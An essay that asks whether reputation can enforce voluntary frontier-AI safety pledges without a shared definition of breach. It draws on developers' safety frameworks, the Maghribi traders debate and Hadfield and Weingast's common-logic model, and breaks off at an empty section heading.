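# Whether AI safety pledges can be enforced by reputation without a shared definition of a breach

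## How reputation could enforce an AI safety pledge

Companies that build the most capable AI models have made safety pledges, which are public promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, restrain models found to have them, and withhold models in extreme cases. Only some of these pledges are legally binding. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management efforts in the industry remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal duties. A developer that breaks a voluntary pledge therefore mainly risks its reputation. The damage depends on how many of the people who deal with the developer hold the breach against it, and they can hardly do so together unless they see the same conduct as a breach. A breach here means conduct that falls short of the applicable standard, whether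 or not harm follows.

Developers make most of these promises in safety frameworks, which are documents they publish stating which risks they track, at what level they act and what they then do. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. One threshold in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

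METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Much of the growth followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish a framework if they had not already done so. The sixteen, named in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), include Chinese and Emirati firms as well as the large American ones. Four more companies joined later. The Seoul text is a joint commitment, meaning a single set of promises that several developers have endorsed, but much of what they promised was that each would write its own framework.

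### Leaving alone and leaving together

A hypothetical developer called Ostler promises in its framework to release a model only after adequate testing of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Biologists spend two weeks questioning the model as a novice might and find little to worry about. Ostler publishes the results and releases the model. The head of purchasing at a hospital chain that rents the model reads the results and calls the testing adequate. The risk officer at a bank that also rents it disagrees, because the testers never tried to remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In her view, they measured how willing the model was to help and learned little about how much help it could give.

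Punishment is bilateral when only the party that feels wronged acts, as when a bank takes its business elsewhere and nobody else responds. In multilateral reputational enforcement, many parties, including those the promise-breaker did not wrong, punish it by withdrawing trade, trust or cooperation. In *Debate Regarding the Maghribi Traders*, the economic historian Greif attributes such a system to a group of eleventh-century Mediterranean merchants, though other historians dispute this reading.

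A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose Ostler earns an extra $30 million by shipping now instead of testing for two more months, and it has ten large customers worth $5 million each. If only the bank leaves, Ostler loses $5 million and still profits from shipping early. If all ten leave, it loses $50 million, which is more than it gained. But if the hospital's buyer and four others think the testing was adequate, only five customers leave, and Ostler loses $25 million and still comes out ahead. At least seven of the ten must leave before shipping early loses it money. Enforcement by reputation therefore requires agreement only among parties who can together withdraw more than the developer gained, and a single very large customer might be enough.

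Safety pledges probably depend on punishment by third parties more than ordinary commerce does. A merchant whose agent pockets the proceeds loses money and eventually finds out. But if Ostler releases a model after a cursory test for weapons-related abilities, usually nobody is harmed that day. If only the injured punished Ostler, punishment would come after the disaster, and from people who may have no business with Ostler to withdraw.

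A developer's audiences do have something to withdraw. They are the people and organisations whose dealings with the developer depend on its record, such as customers, staff, investors, insurers, governments and rivals. Customers can stop buying, staff can quit, investors can ask for a lower price, and insurers can ask for a higher premium. Rivals can stop sharing information about threats, which several developers say they exchange. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the organisation SaferAI, cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

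There is some evidence that these audiences act, but less evidence that they act on the same thing. Staff have acted most visibly. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within one week in February. In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes Robinson's explanation that the companies are not being nearly careful enough, and that the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules or new laws and change the culture. An insider's complaint about culture may deserve a great deal of weight, but customers cannot learn from it which promise the company broke.

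Investors responded quite differently to criticism of Anthropic in November 2026. *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a public statement on the company's risk-taking that the centre led. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. The statement came out one day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and investors bought more than $81 billion of them, a record. An investor could share the signatories' view of the risks and still expect a profit, so the two groups did not necessarily disagree about what counts as a breach. As Hiscott and Hendrycks present it, the statement was also about the danger of what Anthropic is doing rather than a broken promise.

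Governments have sanctions that other audiences lack. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already pointed to the law in alleging that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control over its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A watchdog has little business of its own to withdraw from a developer, but it can tell the other audiences that the developer has broken its word. They then have to decide whether they agree.

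### The rule, the facts and the verdict

The hospital's buyer and the bank's risk officer could disagree about which rule applies to Ostler, what Ostler did, or whether what it did broke the rule. These disagreements are easy to confuse because each can lead one person to allege a breach and leave another unconcerned.

Two customers may disagree about the facts because they have heard different stories about how long the tests lasted or what the biologists found. This is a serious problem for any reputation system, and especially for one that covers AI developers, who make their most important decisions in private. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's published commitments may not match its internal practice, which could be better or worse. Audits and whistleblowers can help establish the facts, but they would not help with Ostler, because both of its customers have read and believe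 the same test results.

The rule is hard to pin down because the risk officer and the hospital's buyer could disagree about it without either getting a fact wrong. The risk officer thinks a proper test must bring out everything a model can do. METR found a similar commitment in seven of the twelve published frameworks. If Ostler's framework has no such commitment, she is holding Ostler to a promise that other companies made. She might defend this by saying the practice is common enough for any customer to expect it. The buyer might say that Ostler should be held only to its own words.

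Developers also rewrite their frameworks, which makes it even harder to choose which rule to apply. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy in May 2025, version 3.0 in February 2026, and four more versions since then. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3 removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Suppose Ostler had done the same between the day the bank signed its contract and the day the model shipped. A customer who judges by the text in force at signing and one who judges by the text in force at release could reach opposite conclusions about a decision not to pause. An open and well-argued revision would make it clear that the rule had changed, but would not settle whether people who relied on the old rule have to accept the new one.

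Even if both customers accept that the only rule that counts is Ostler's own framework, as it appeared on its website on release day, they can still disagree about the verdict, because the key word in that version is "adequate". The hospital's buyer thinks two weeks with qualified biologists is adequate and the risk officer thinks it isn't, and reading more of the framework or Ostler's test results won't settle the disagreement.

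Without a shared definition of a breach, people may disagree about what a safety pledge requires and whether particular conduct violates it. A shared conduct standard, meaning a rule known to all the punishers that separates breaches from other conduct, would settle both questions if it were precise enough. It would not make it any easier to find out what a company had done, so customers could have a perfect definition of a breach and still fail to notice one.

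### Clauses to check and clauses to weigh

How much room there is to dispute whether a pledge was broken depends on its wording. A bright-line clause is a promise whose fulfilment outsiders can check without judgment, such as publishing a document by a date. The text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes one. The Seoul signatories undertook to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published no framework. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published one.

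The remaining two companies show that even a clear test can leave some cases in doubt. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. Whether they kept the promise depends on what counts as a safety framework focused on severe risks, which takes some judgment. Still, only two of the sixteen companies are in doubt, and everybody can see why.

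Researchers can also make a vague promise easier to check by breaking it into smaller questions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded sixteen companies on eight commitments from 2023. One indicator was whether a company had added its AI systems to its existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. It concluded that future commitments need clear definitions and some means of public verification. Such grading can give audiences a common scorecard only if they accept the graders' choice of questions, and the companies never agreed to be judged by those questions.

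A judgment clause is a promise whose fulfilment depends on an evaluative word such as "adequate", "severe" or "intolerable". In a typical one, OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized" (as quoted by METR). An outsider who knew every safeguard OpenAI had put in place would still have to decide how much risk reduction is sufficient. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Those decisions determine what OpenAI does, but customers and regulators can still disagree that the company kept its promise.

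A pledge made up only of bright lines has risks, because nobody knows yet which tests will matter most for future models, and a limit that is easy to check may be the wrong limit. If Ostler had promised two weeks of testing by five biologists, both of its customers would agree that it had kept its word. The risk officer would have just as much reason to worry about the model's refusals, but she would have lost the clause that let her complain. Stelling and colleagues see the same tension in the real documents, where discretionary wording may suit a company that is still learning how to manage new risks but makes it hard for outsiders to determine whether the company has kept its commitments.

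There are four possible answers to whether and how Ostler's customers can act together. The first is that they need shared rules, because people who classify conduct differently will punish different things, and the developer will have little to fear from any of them. The second is that each developer's own framework is enough, since audiences can hold each company to what it wrote even if the frameworks differ. The third is that joint commitments such as the Seoul text already provide a shared standard, because the signatories publicly made the same promises. The fourth is that a common judge can replace common rules. *The Role Of Institutions In The Revival Of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) argues that private judges played a similar role in medieval commerce, letting merchants punish cheats without each having to know how everyone else had behaved.

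## How merchant communities settled what counted as cheating

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh century, are the best-known historical support for the view that Ostler's customers need shared rules before they can punish it. In Greif's account of their multilateral reputational enforcement, the traders heard about one another's dishonesty by letter and refused to hire the culprits, which they could do because they shared an idea of how an honest trader behaves. Historians have argued mostly about how much the traders used courts, but the shared idea of honesty matters more for safety pledges.

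### Agents abroad and letters home

The Maghribi traders came from the Muslim West (Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt). A merchant in Fustat, or Old Cairo, could avoid the cost and danger of a sea voyage by using a trader in Palermo as his agent. The agent received the goods, paid the customs and bribes, and decided when to sell, to whom and at what price. Because the merchant was not there to see the sale, the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

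Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem by forming what he called a coalition. Its implicit terms were that members hired only other members as agents, and that no member would ever hire an agent who had cheated another member. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, quote these terms from Greif's earlier work but reject his theory.

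This could work only if news travelled, and the traders wrote about each other a great deal. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, cites the historian Jessica Goldberg's estimate that about 15 per cent of the content of their letters concerned other traders' behaviour. Only reports of transactions took up more space. A merchant had to be able to find out about an agent's past before hiring him, though he did not have to know about every theft in the Mediterranean.

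It is less obvious why a merchant in Alexandria would turn away a capable agent who had robbed a stranger in Fustat. Greif's answer is that a known cheat costs more to keep honest. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, restates the model compactly. If an agent has no other source of income, the lowest wage that keeps him honest is

W = α × [1 − δ(1 − τ) − δτH], where H = h / [1 − δ(1 − h)].

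Here α is what the agent could steal, and δ is the value he puts on next year's money relative to this year's. τ is the chance that he and his merchant have to part for reasons beyond their control, and h is the chance that an agent out of work finds a new merchant in a given year.

Imagine a hypothetical agent who could steal 100 dinars and who values a dinar next year at nine-tenths of a dinar now. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that he and his merchant have to part, and an honest agent out of work has an even chance of being hired. Under these assumptions, he will stay honest if he earns about 11 dinars a year. A known cheat, whom no other merchant will hire, needs 19, because stealing would lose him only his current job, while an honest agent would also lose his prospects with other merchants if that job ended. The merchant in Alexandria therefore saves about 8 dinars a year by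 hiring an honest agent instead, and he punishes the cheat even if he doesn't care about the victim.

That saving depends on what the merchant expects other merchants to do. If many of them would still hire the agent because they don't think he cheated anyone, the agent again has something to lose, and the merchant has less reason to avoid him. But the model doesn't include such disagreements, because its agents are either honest or cheat, and everyone who knows what an agent did knows which.

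Another of the coalition's rules made agreement even more important. If an agent cheated a merchant who was a known cheat himself, the other members did not count it as cheating. So an agent who pocketed the proceeds of a sale could be ruined or suffer nothing, depending on the merchant's reputation. Traders who disagreed about whether the merchant was a cheat would also disagree about the agent, and perhaps later about anyone who cheated the agent.

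### What an honest agent does

Running off with a merchant's goods is cheating by any definition. Greif also counts neglect of duty as a way for agents to take advantage, and neglect is much harder to recognise. A merchant might write to his agent to sell some pepper without saying what to do if the price halved in the week it arrived. Letters took so long that the agent could hardly write back and wait for a reply.

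Greif's solution is a "merchants' law", a set of customary rules for how an honest agent acts when his instructions don't cover the situation. Where a merchant had given clear orders, the agent was expected to follow them. One agent explained that he had acted so that nobody could accuse him of doing something he had not been told to do. An agent who had no clear orders but followed the customary rules could presumably lose his merchant's money and keep his good name, because traders who had never met him would judge the loss in the same way. Ostler's customers have no comparable rules for what counts as "adequate" testing.

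Greif reports several quarrels from the letters, which differ in how much they depended on rules about what counted as cheating. Around 1040 Ya'qub ibn 'Allan, a merchant in Fustat, accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of failing to hand over the revenue from a sale. Ya'qub appealed to the Jewish court several times without success. In the surviving appeal, he threatened to publicize Yahya's conduct among Jewish communities in east and west, and above all in Jerusalem, where almost every community had representatives. After a power of attorney in the case arrived in Tunisia, people there turned against Yahya, and those who owed him money withheld it.

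Yahya wrote that he wanted only to clear his name and would do whatever the court decided. The Nagid, who led the Jewish community in North Africa, comforted him by saying that Ya'qub had made such accusations before and that people remembered them. Milgrom and colleagues describe private judges who settled disputes, but no single judge settled this one. A court heard the complaint and the Nagid gave his opinion, but Yahya's debtors had already made up their own minds and acted.

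That verdict rested on the rule that an agent must hand over what he earns on a merchant's behalf. Nothing in Greif's account suggests that Yahya claimed a right to keep the money, so the dispute was about the facts. A trader in Tunisia could tell without an elaborate code that keeping the money, if Yahya had done so, was wrong. The nearest equivalent in a safety pledge is a bright-line clause.

Another trader, Khalluf ben Musa of Palermo, sold pepper belonging to Yeshu'a ben Isma'il of Alexandria at a low price because he was afraid of arousing suspicion, and later sold his own pepper for more. He had stolen nothing, and according to Greif he had no legal duty to compensate Yeshu'a, but he shared the gain with him anyway. Greif thinks he did so to protect his reputation among the other traders, since he was planning to do less business with Yeshu'a. Edwards and Ogilvie, as Greif reports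 them, think he wanted an easier end to an unsatisfactory partnership.

If Greif is right about the motive, the case counts slightly against the idea that merchants had a clear law. Khalluf would have had little reason to pay if custom plainly allowed the sale, and he would have owed the money if custom plainly forbade it. He may instead have been unsure how other traders would see the sale, and paid to avoid finding out. A vague standard can still discipline people who worry about their reputation, though it may do less to restrain someone willing to argue.

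Greif acknowledges that little is known about the content of these rules. He supposes that the traders shared an understanding of proper conduct, but says his theory leaves open what they considered cheating. The shared standard is therefore partly an inference from the fact that traders in different ports seem to have punished the same people.

The merchants may not have set the standard alone. Greif accepts that the courts helped to define what counted as taking advantage of a merchant, and that traders often sat in the Jewish court as lay judges. He also cites a finding by the historian Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman that Jewish law influenced the traders' norms of good conduct. Under that law, for example, an unpaid agent, as most Maghribi agents were, did not have to make good a loss that nobody had witnessed if he took an oath. If traders learned from such rules what they could blame an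 agent for, part of their shared standard was written law that a court could enforce.

### How much the traders used courts

Almost everything known about the Maghribi traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded writings in a Fustat synagogue. Edwards and Ogilvie use the same documents as Greif and conclude that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed. They argue that the traders took disputes to Jewish courts and could then go to Muslim ones, and that the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay.

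Edwards and Ogilvie also point out that informal cooperation between traders usually accompanied formal partnerships. A partnership agreement set out what each party had invested, how they would divide profits and losses, and when they would present accounts. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right about how much these agreements mattered, a trader could often have found the definition of a breach in the agreement itself, without consulting any community-wide custom. That would be closer to judging Ostler by its own framework than by rules common to all developers.

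Greif replied that he had claimed only that courts did little to keep overseas agents honest, not that the traders never used them. He supported this claim by counting documents. Of the 745 documents in the main collection he examined, 29 are court documents, and only 12 of those concern trade. Six of the 12 are contracts, three reflect disputes between merchants and agents, and three more might be related to such disputes. At most six documents, or 0.8 per cent of the collection, therefore bear on lawsuits between merchants and agents. He also says that Edwards and Ogilvie's references contain at most four such disputes among Maghribis, one of which they cite 13 times.

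The number of lawsuits doesn't settle how well the courts worked, because people who know that a court will punish them may behave well and never appear in it, and people who know that a court is useless won't bother to sue. Greif concedes this, so he turns to how strong the courts were. Merchants had good reasons to prefer other ways of settling disputes. The Jewish court awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments, and it struggled to find agents who had moved away. One merchant began a partnership in about 1075 and received neither accounts nor money, but he went to court only in about 1085, after hearing that his partner was in Fustat. The Muslim authorities became involved in only one agency dispute among Maghribis, and a trader's son died after they tortured him.

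Greif's comparison with Genoa is probably better evidence for his side. A study of thousands of letters in one sixteenth-century Genoese archive found none that revealed the details of a deal to someone outside it, whereas the Maghribis filled their letters with such news. Sending this news is useful only if the recipients might act on it.

The two sides ended up somewhat closer than their language suggests. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements informally, but they deny that it was exclusive or that anyone could say exactly who belonged to it. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, likewise thinks the business community, acting as a group, helped with enforcement, but in a rather different way from the one Greif describes.

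News may have spread about as well whether or not the group had clear boundaries. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, drew on more than 200 of the merchants' letters and found close clusters of traders joined by a few bridges. She argues that reputation could support trade through such a network with little or no help from public courts, even among large numbers of people far apart. AI developers' audiences are at least as well connected, and a complaint about Ostler could reach every customer, investor and regulator within an hour.

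But people who hear the same complaint may judge it differently. The Maghribis had an advantage here, because Greif found that 71 per cent of those who appear repeatedly in his sample worked both as merchants and as agents, against 21 per cent in twelfth-century Genoa. A trader who condemned someone else's agent might soon be working as an agent himself, so he knew the work and had reason to favour a standard that he could meet. Of the parties that might punish an AI developer, only rival developers do the same work. The hospital chain and the bank will never have to test a model for weapons-related abilities. But rival developers have their own reasons for wanting a lenient standard or a competitor's disgrace.

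### Punishing when the facts are uncertain

Traders also punished people before anyone had established what they had done. Abun ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that nobody had suffered as much rejection as he had, and that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. In Goldberg's account, which Greif quotes, Abun eventually cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network of associates.

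Edwards and Ogilvie treat this as a legal case because the translation of Abun's letter they used mentions a court. Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, could mean almost any place where people gathered, including a courtyard or a reception hall. His reading makes the story better evidence that traders punished wrongs done to others, but also more worrying, since the traders would then have acted on talk at a gathering.

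Harbord shows why this is a problem for Greif's model as well as for Abun. Suppose a merchant knows what his own agent did but cannot directly observe other merchants' agents. If replacing an agent costs anything, the merchant gains nothing by dismissing one who cheats. He will keep the cheat, other agents will expect the same treatment, and they will all steal. Greif's equilibrium therefore holds only if changing agents is free or every merchant observes every agent, and Harbord finds neither assumption realistic.

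He repairs the model with a practice that Greif himself had reported: the traders shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. The payment must be at least what the agent gained by cheating, but less than what he would lose if the traders shunned him for good. An agent who cheats will then always prefer to pay than be shunned, and since he cannot profit from cheating, he has no reason to try it.

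Compensation lets a merchant make money by accusing an honest agent. Harbord suggests that this may be why the traders had their rule about cheating a cheat, under which an accused merchant lost his protection against dishonest agents. A merchant who habitually invented claims therefore risked theft by anyone he hired. The Nagid's remark about Ya'qub's earlier accusations suggests a milder check, since people who remember a merchant's false claims will give less weight to his next one.

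The difference between the two punishments matters most when merchants sometimes misjudge whether an agent cheated. If they permanently shun every suspected cheat, trade collapses once enough agents have lost their good name. They also risk less in each transaction from the start. Compensation avoids the collapse because an agent can recover from a false accusation. Customers of AI developers have even fewer alternatives than the merchants did, since METR counted only twelve developers with published frameworks. A bank that permanently stopped using each developer it suspected might soon have none left to rent a model from.

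Harbord's merchants, though, are uncertain only about what an agent did, not about whether it was wrong. Compensation would probably work less well if they disagreed about that, because an agent who thought he had behaved properly might refuse to pay, and the traders who agreed with him would keep hiring him. Similarly, if the bank asked Ostler to make amends by running two more months of tests, Ostler could answer that its other customers were satisfied with the first two weeks.

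### Local custom, contracts and written codes

In *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market*, Benson (2010) makes a much broader claim than Greif's, which concerns a single community. He describes a "Law Merchant", a body of customary law that merchants made, judged and enforced for themselves and that governed commerce across medieval Europe. He thinks something like it appears wherever commerce does, and finds it again in colonial America and in Eastern Europe. On this view, enough dealings between AI developers and their customers should produce common rules for developers without anyone having to draft them.

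Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, argues that a uniform customary law among merchants could not have existed. She argues that the most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes, and that custom usually changed when merchants carried it from one place to another. In a later article, republished on the website Brewminate, she adds that medieval references to merchants' custom mostly concerned privileges of jurisdiction or procedure, such as the right to offer account books as proof or to have a dispute heard quickly, and seldom concerned substantive rules. Such privileges affected how a merchant could argue that someone had cheated him, without defining cheating.

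Kadens also argues that merchants did not need a uniform law to trade across borders, because intermediaries such as brokers helped them deal with local custom. A foreign merchant did not have to share the town's idea of a fair sale if he employed someone who understood it. A group like the Maghribis could still have had its own merchants' law, so Kadens's argument does not contradict Greif's account. But it suggests that a standard shared by people who know each other's business will not spread to strangers by itself. The people who might punish an AI developer are mostly strangers to one another and work under different laws.

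It is also unclear whether the rules came before the punishment. The letters date from a time when Maghribi agents already feared what other traders would think. Some of the standard must have been in place by then, or Yahya's debtors in Tunisia could not have taken offence at a complaint from Egypt. The finer points may have developed over a generation of quarrels, each of which gave traders a chance to learn what others would tolerate. The view that shared rules come first is easiest to defend if it claims only that punishers must agree about the particular conduct they are punishing. We cannot tell from the Maghribi letters whether they also need a complete code beforehand.

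Other merchants did write complete codes. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) reports that the American cotton industry has almost entirely left the public legal system and replaced it with one of the oldest and most complex systems of private commercial law. A buyer and a seller under such a system can consult the same text even if they have never met and come from places with different habits. The industry also uses quality intermediaries, third parties who can determine whether a shipment met the terms of the contract. Together, the written terms and the outside check remove most of the reasons two honest observers might disagree about whether the seller fell short.

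As Bernstein points out, the intermediary can establish that the goods did not conform to the contract without learning whether the seller shipped them deliberately or by mistake. Nor can the intermediary tell whether a buyer who complained about good cotton really believed it was bad. A court awarding damages can often ignore such questions, but someone deciding whether to trust the seller again will want answers. If Ostler had promised to follow a common testing standard and an inspector found that it had skipped a required test, the hospital's buyer and the bank's risk officer would at last agree that it had broken its pledge. They might still disagree about whether to leave if one thought the biologists had forgotten the test and the other thought Ostler had told them to skip it.

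## Why people who punish together need one definition of a breach

Greif's model leaves out disagreement about what counts as cheating, which is central to the model in *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011). In that model, people can see exactly what a seller did and still disagree about whether it was wrong, much like Ostler's customers. The paper shows how they could punish the seller together if they had a common rule.

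### Two buyers and one seller

Two buyers, A and B, each buy a good from the same seller every period, indefinitely. Each values the good at V and pays a price P in advance. Filling an order properly costs the seller c. With probability θ, the seller gets a chance to save that cost by delivering something that falls short. A buyer who thinks this delivery wrongs her gets no value from it. No court can make the seller pay. The buyer's only recourse is to stop buying for a period, which costs her the profit she would have made.

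Both buyers see every delivery, so nobody disputes the facts. But each judges her own deals by what Hadfield and Weingast call an "idiosyncratic logic", a private way of reasoning that other people cannot reproduce. For example, most buyers might accept delivery within ten days, while B runs her factory on just-in-time deliveries and considers the ninth day too late. She can't settle the disagreement by reporting a fact, because she and the others weigh the same facts differently. Her view may also change as her business does. The bank's risk officer has a similar private idea of what makes Ostler's tests adequate.

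A buyer who boycotts alone achieves nothing. By skimping on one order the seller saves c today. If one buyer then stays away for a period, the seller loses P − c, discounted by δ because the loss comes later. One boycotter therefore deters the seller only if δ(P − c) is greater than c, and two only if 2δ(P − c) is. Hadfield and Weingast study the cases in between, where it takes both buyers:

δP / (1 + δ) < c < 2δP / (1 + 2δ).

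Suppose the price is 100, the cost is 55 and δ is 0.9. The seller saves 55 by skimping, and loses 40.5 if one buyer stays away or 81 if both do. Skimping is therefore profitable unless both stay away, and a buyer who boycotts alone gives up her own profit without changing the seller's behavior.

Buyer B has no obvious reason to give up a period's profit over a wrong done to buyer A, especially if B wouldn't have called it a wrong. Hadfield and Weingast propose a "common logic", a public system for classifying conduct, supplied by a third party such as a merchants' guild, village elders or the courts of English common law. After a bad delivery, A stops buying for two periods and announces whose rule she is applying. B sees this and, if the rule suits B well enough, joins the boycott in the second period. From then on, both buyers boycott the seller after any breach of that rule, whichever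 of them it harms, and the seller, who can consult the same rule, stops breaking it.

B joins for selfish reasons, since the seller will also stop doing to her whatever the rule forbids. The rule must therefore forbid enough of what she regards as wrong. Let r be a buyer's estimate of how likely it is, when the seller next has a chance to wrong her, that the common rule and her own judgment would both condemn it. The buyers will take part only if

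r for A ≥ (1/p) × [(1 − δ²) / δ²] × K, and r for B ≥ [(1 − δ) / δ] × K, where K = [(1 − θ)V − P] / θV.

Here p is A's estimate of the chance that B will join her. K is a buyer's average profit from an undeterred seller, divided by the average value she loses to bad deliveries. The minimum is higher for A because she sits out two periods instead of one, and may gain nothing by it.

If the good is worth 150 to each buyer and the seller has a chance to skimp on one order in five, K is two-thirds. B will join the boycott if the rule condemns at least 7 per cent of what she would regard as wrongs. A needs at least 16 per cent to start it if she is certain that B will join, and 31 per cent if she thinks B is as likely to join as not. With these made-up numbers, the buyers can disagree widely about right and wrong and still enforce a rule together. The just-in-time manufacturer may be better off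 accepting a ten-day rule, because a loose rule that both buyers enforce protects her better than a strict one that she enforces alone.

Once the arrangement is running, A also has a reason to punish wrongs done to B. If A keeps buying after a breach, B will conclude that the rule no longer suits A and stop boycotting too, and the seller will go back to skimping. So A gives up a period's profit to keep a protection she still wants. In the model by Milgrom and colleagues, traders boycott partly because others would punish them if they didn't. Hadfield and Weingast reject this mechanism, in part because buyers with private standards have no agreed way to tell who deserves that punishment.

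### What the common rule has to be like

A rule that these two buyers will enforce together has to be general, meaning it covers the situations both of them care about, because B won't help enforce a rule that protects only A. Abstract wording helps, since whoever writes the rule doesn't know what B's business will need. But the rule doesn't have to protect people whose help the punishers don't need. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a third buyer, a peasant, to a market in which two members of the elite can already deter the seller, so the elite's rule could ignore wrongs done to the peasant. This is worrying for AI safety, because most of the people a weapon made with Ostler's model might kill buy nothing from Ostler. Its customers could agree on a rule that protects their data and leaves out weapons.

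The rule also has to be public, so that the seller can tell what will set off a boycott and each buyer can tell what the other will do. Hadfield and Weingast think publishing the rule isn't enough, because nobody can list every future circumstance in advance. A buyer also needs a chance to explain her circumstances and argue about how the rule applies. B might accept a rule that doesn't mention just-in-time delivery if she expects a fair hearing when a late shipment stops her factory.

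Legal theorists usually want rules to stay stable so that people know, when they act, how others will judge them. That much stability is enough for the seller, who needs the rule to hold only from delivery to verdict. The buyers need it to last much longer, because they give up profit now in return for years of protection. If Ostler rewrote its framework before every release and gave fair notice each time, it could hardly complain of being judged by a rule it didn't know. But the bank would have little reason to go without a good model this year to defend a clause that might be gone next year.

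Even a stable rule can have gaps or support conflicting answers, so Hadfield and Weingast add that someone must have the authority to decide on one answer. They suggest that this is why an established legal system usually has a single supreme court. A cannot fill this role because B can't predict A's private reasoning and A has an interest in the result. An outside institution that issues verdicts might be able to fill it, even under fairly loose rules.

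Hadfield and Weingast assumed a clear rule and proved that it was enough to support joint punishment. They acknowledge that they did not prove a vague rule would fail. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they made the stronger claim that people can sustain this kind of order only if the institution behind it has features such as stability, openness, universality and clarity.

There is a good informal argument for requiring a clear rule. Suppose B sees A carry on buying after a delivery that B thinks broke the rule. B can infer that A has given up on the rule if it is clear, but if it is vague, A may have read it differently, and B can't tell whether A will still join her in a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that buyers might wait for several failed boycotts before giving up, but they haven't shown that this would work. A buyer would also have to forgo purchases for more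 periods to convince the other that she still supported the rule.

### Ten customers who may disagree

In an invented example with more customers, a seller can gain 30 by cheating. It has ten customers, each worth 1 per period, and a discount factor of 0.8. Each customer who leaves for good from the next period costs the seller 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. If all ten leave, the seller loses 40, which is more than it gains, so cheating doesn't pay.

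Suppose instead that each of the ten customers has a 0.6 probability of seeing the conduct as a breach, and that those who do will leave. On average six leave and the seller loses 24, which is less than the 30 gained by cheating, so cheating is profitable. The seller breaks even at a probability of 0.75, where the expected loss is also 30.

Suppose the boycott holds only if at least eight customers join, and that otherwise they all return immediately and the seller loses nothing. At a probability of 0.6, eight or more customers will see a breach only about 17 per cent of the time, and the expected loss falls to about 5.6. At 0.95, the expected loss is 37.7. The break-even probability rises to about 0.86.

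These figures assume that the customers judge independently, so one customer's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Real customers don't judge fully independently, because they read the same news and consult some of the same experts. At the opposite extreme, all ten always reach the same verdict. The table gives the seller's expected loss in each case.

| Chance that a given customer sees a breach | Each leaves separately | Eight must join, independent verdicts | Eight must join, one shared verdict |
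|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24 | 5.6 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 37.7 | 38 |

At 0.8, cheating is profitable if the customers judge independently but not if they share a verdict, even though each customer is equally likely to see a breach in both cases. This holds only when a boycott needs eight of them. If each departure hurts the seller by itself, the seller's expected loss depends only on how many customers leave on average, not on whether they agree.

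The 5.6 is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone who sees a breach will try to leave. At 0.6, a customer who sees one should expect only a 23 per cent chance that at least seven of the other nine see it too. If leaving costs her a lot, she will stay, and so will others who reason the same way. At 0.95, the chance that at least seven others see it is about 99 per cent.

### When customers can leave separately

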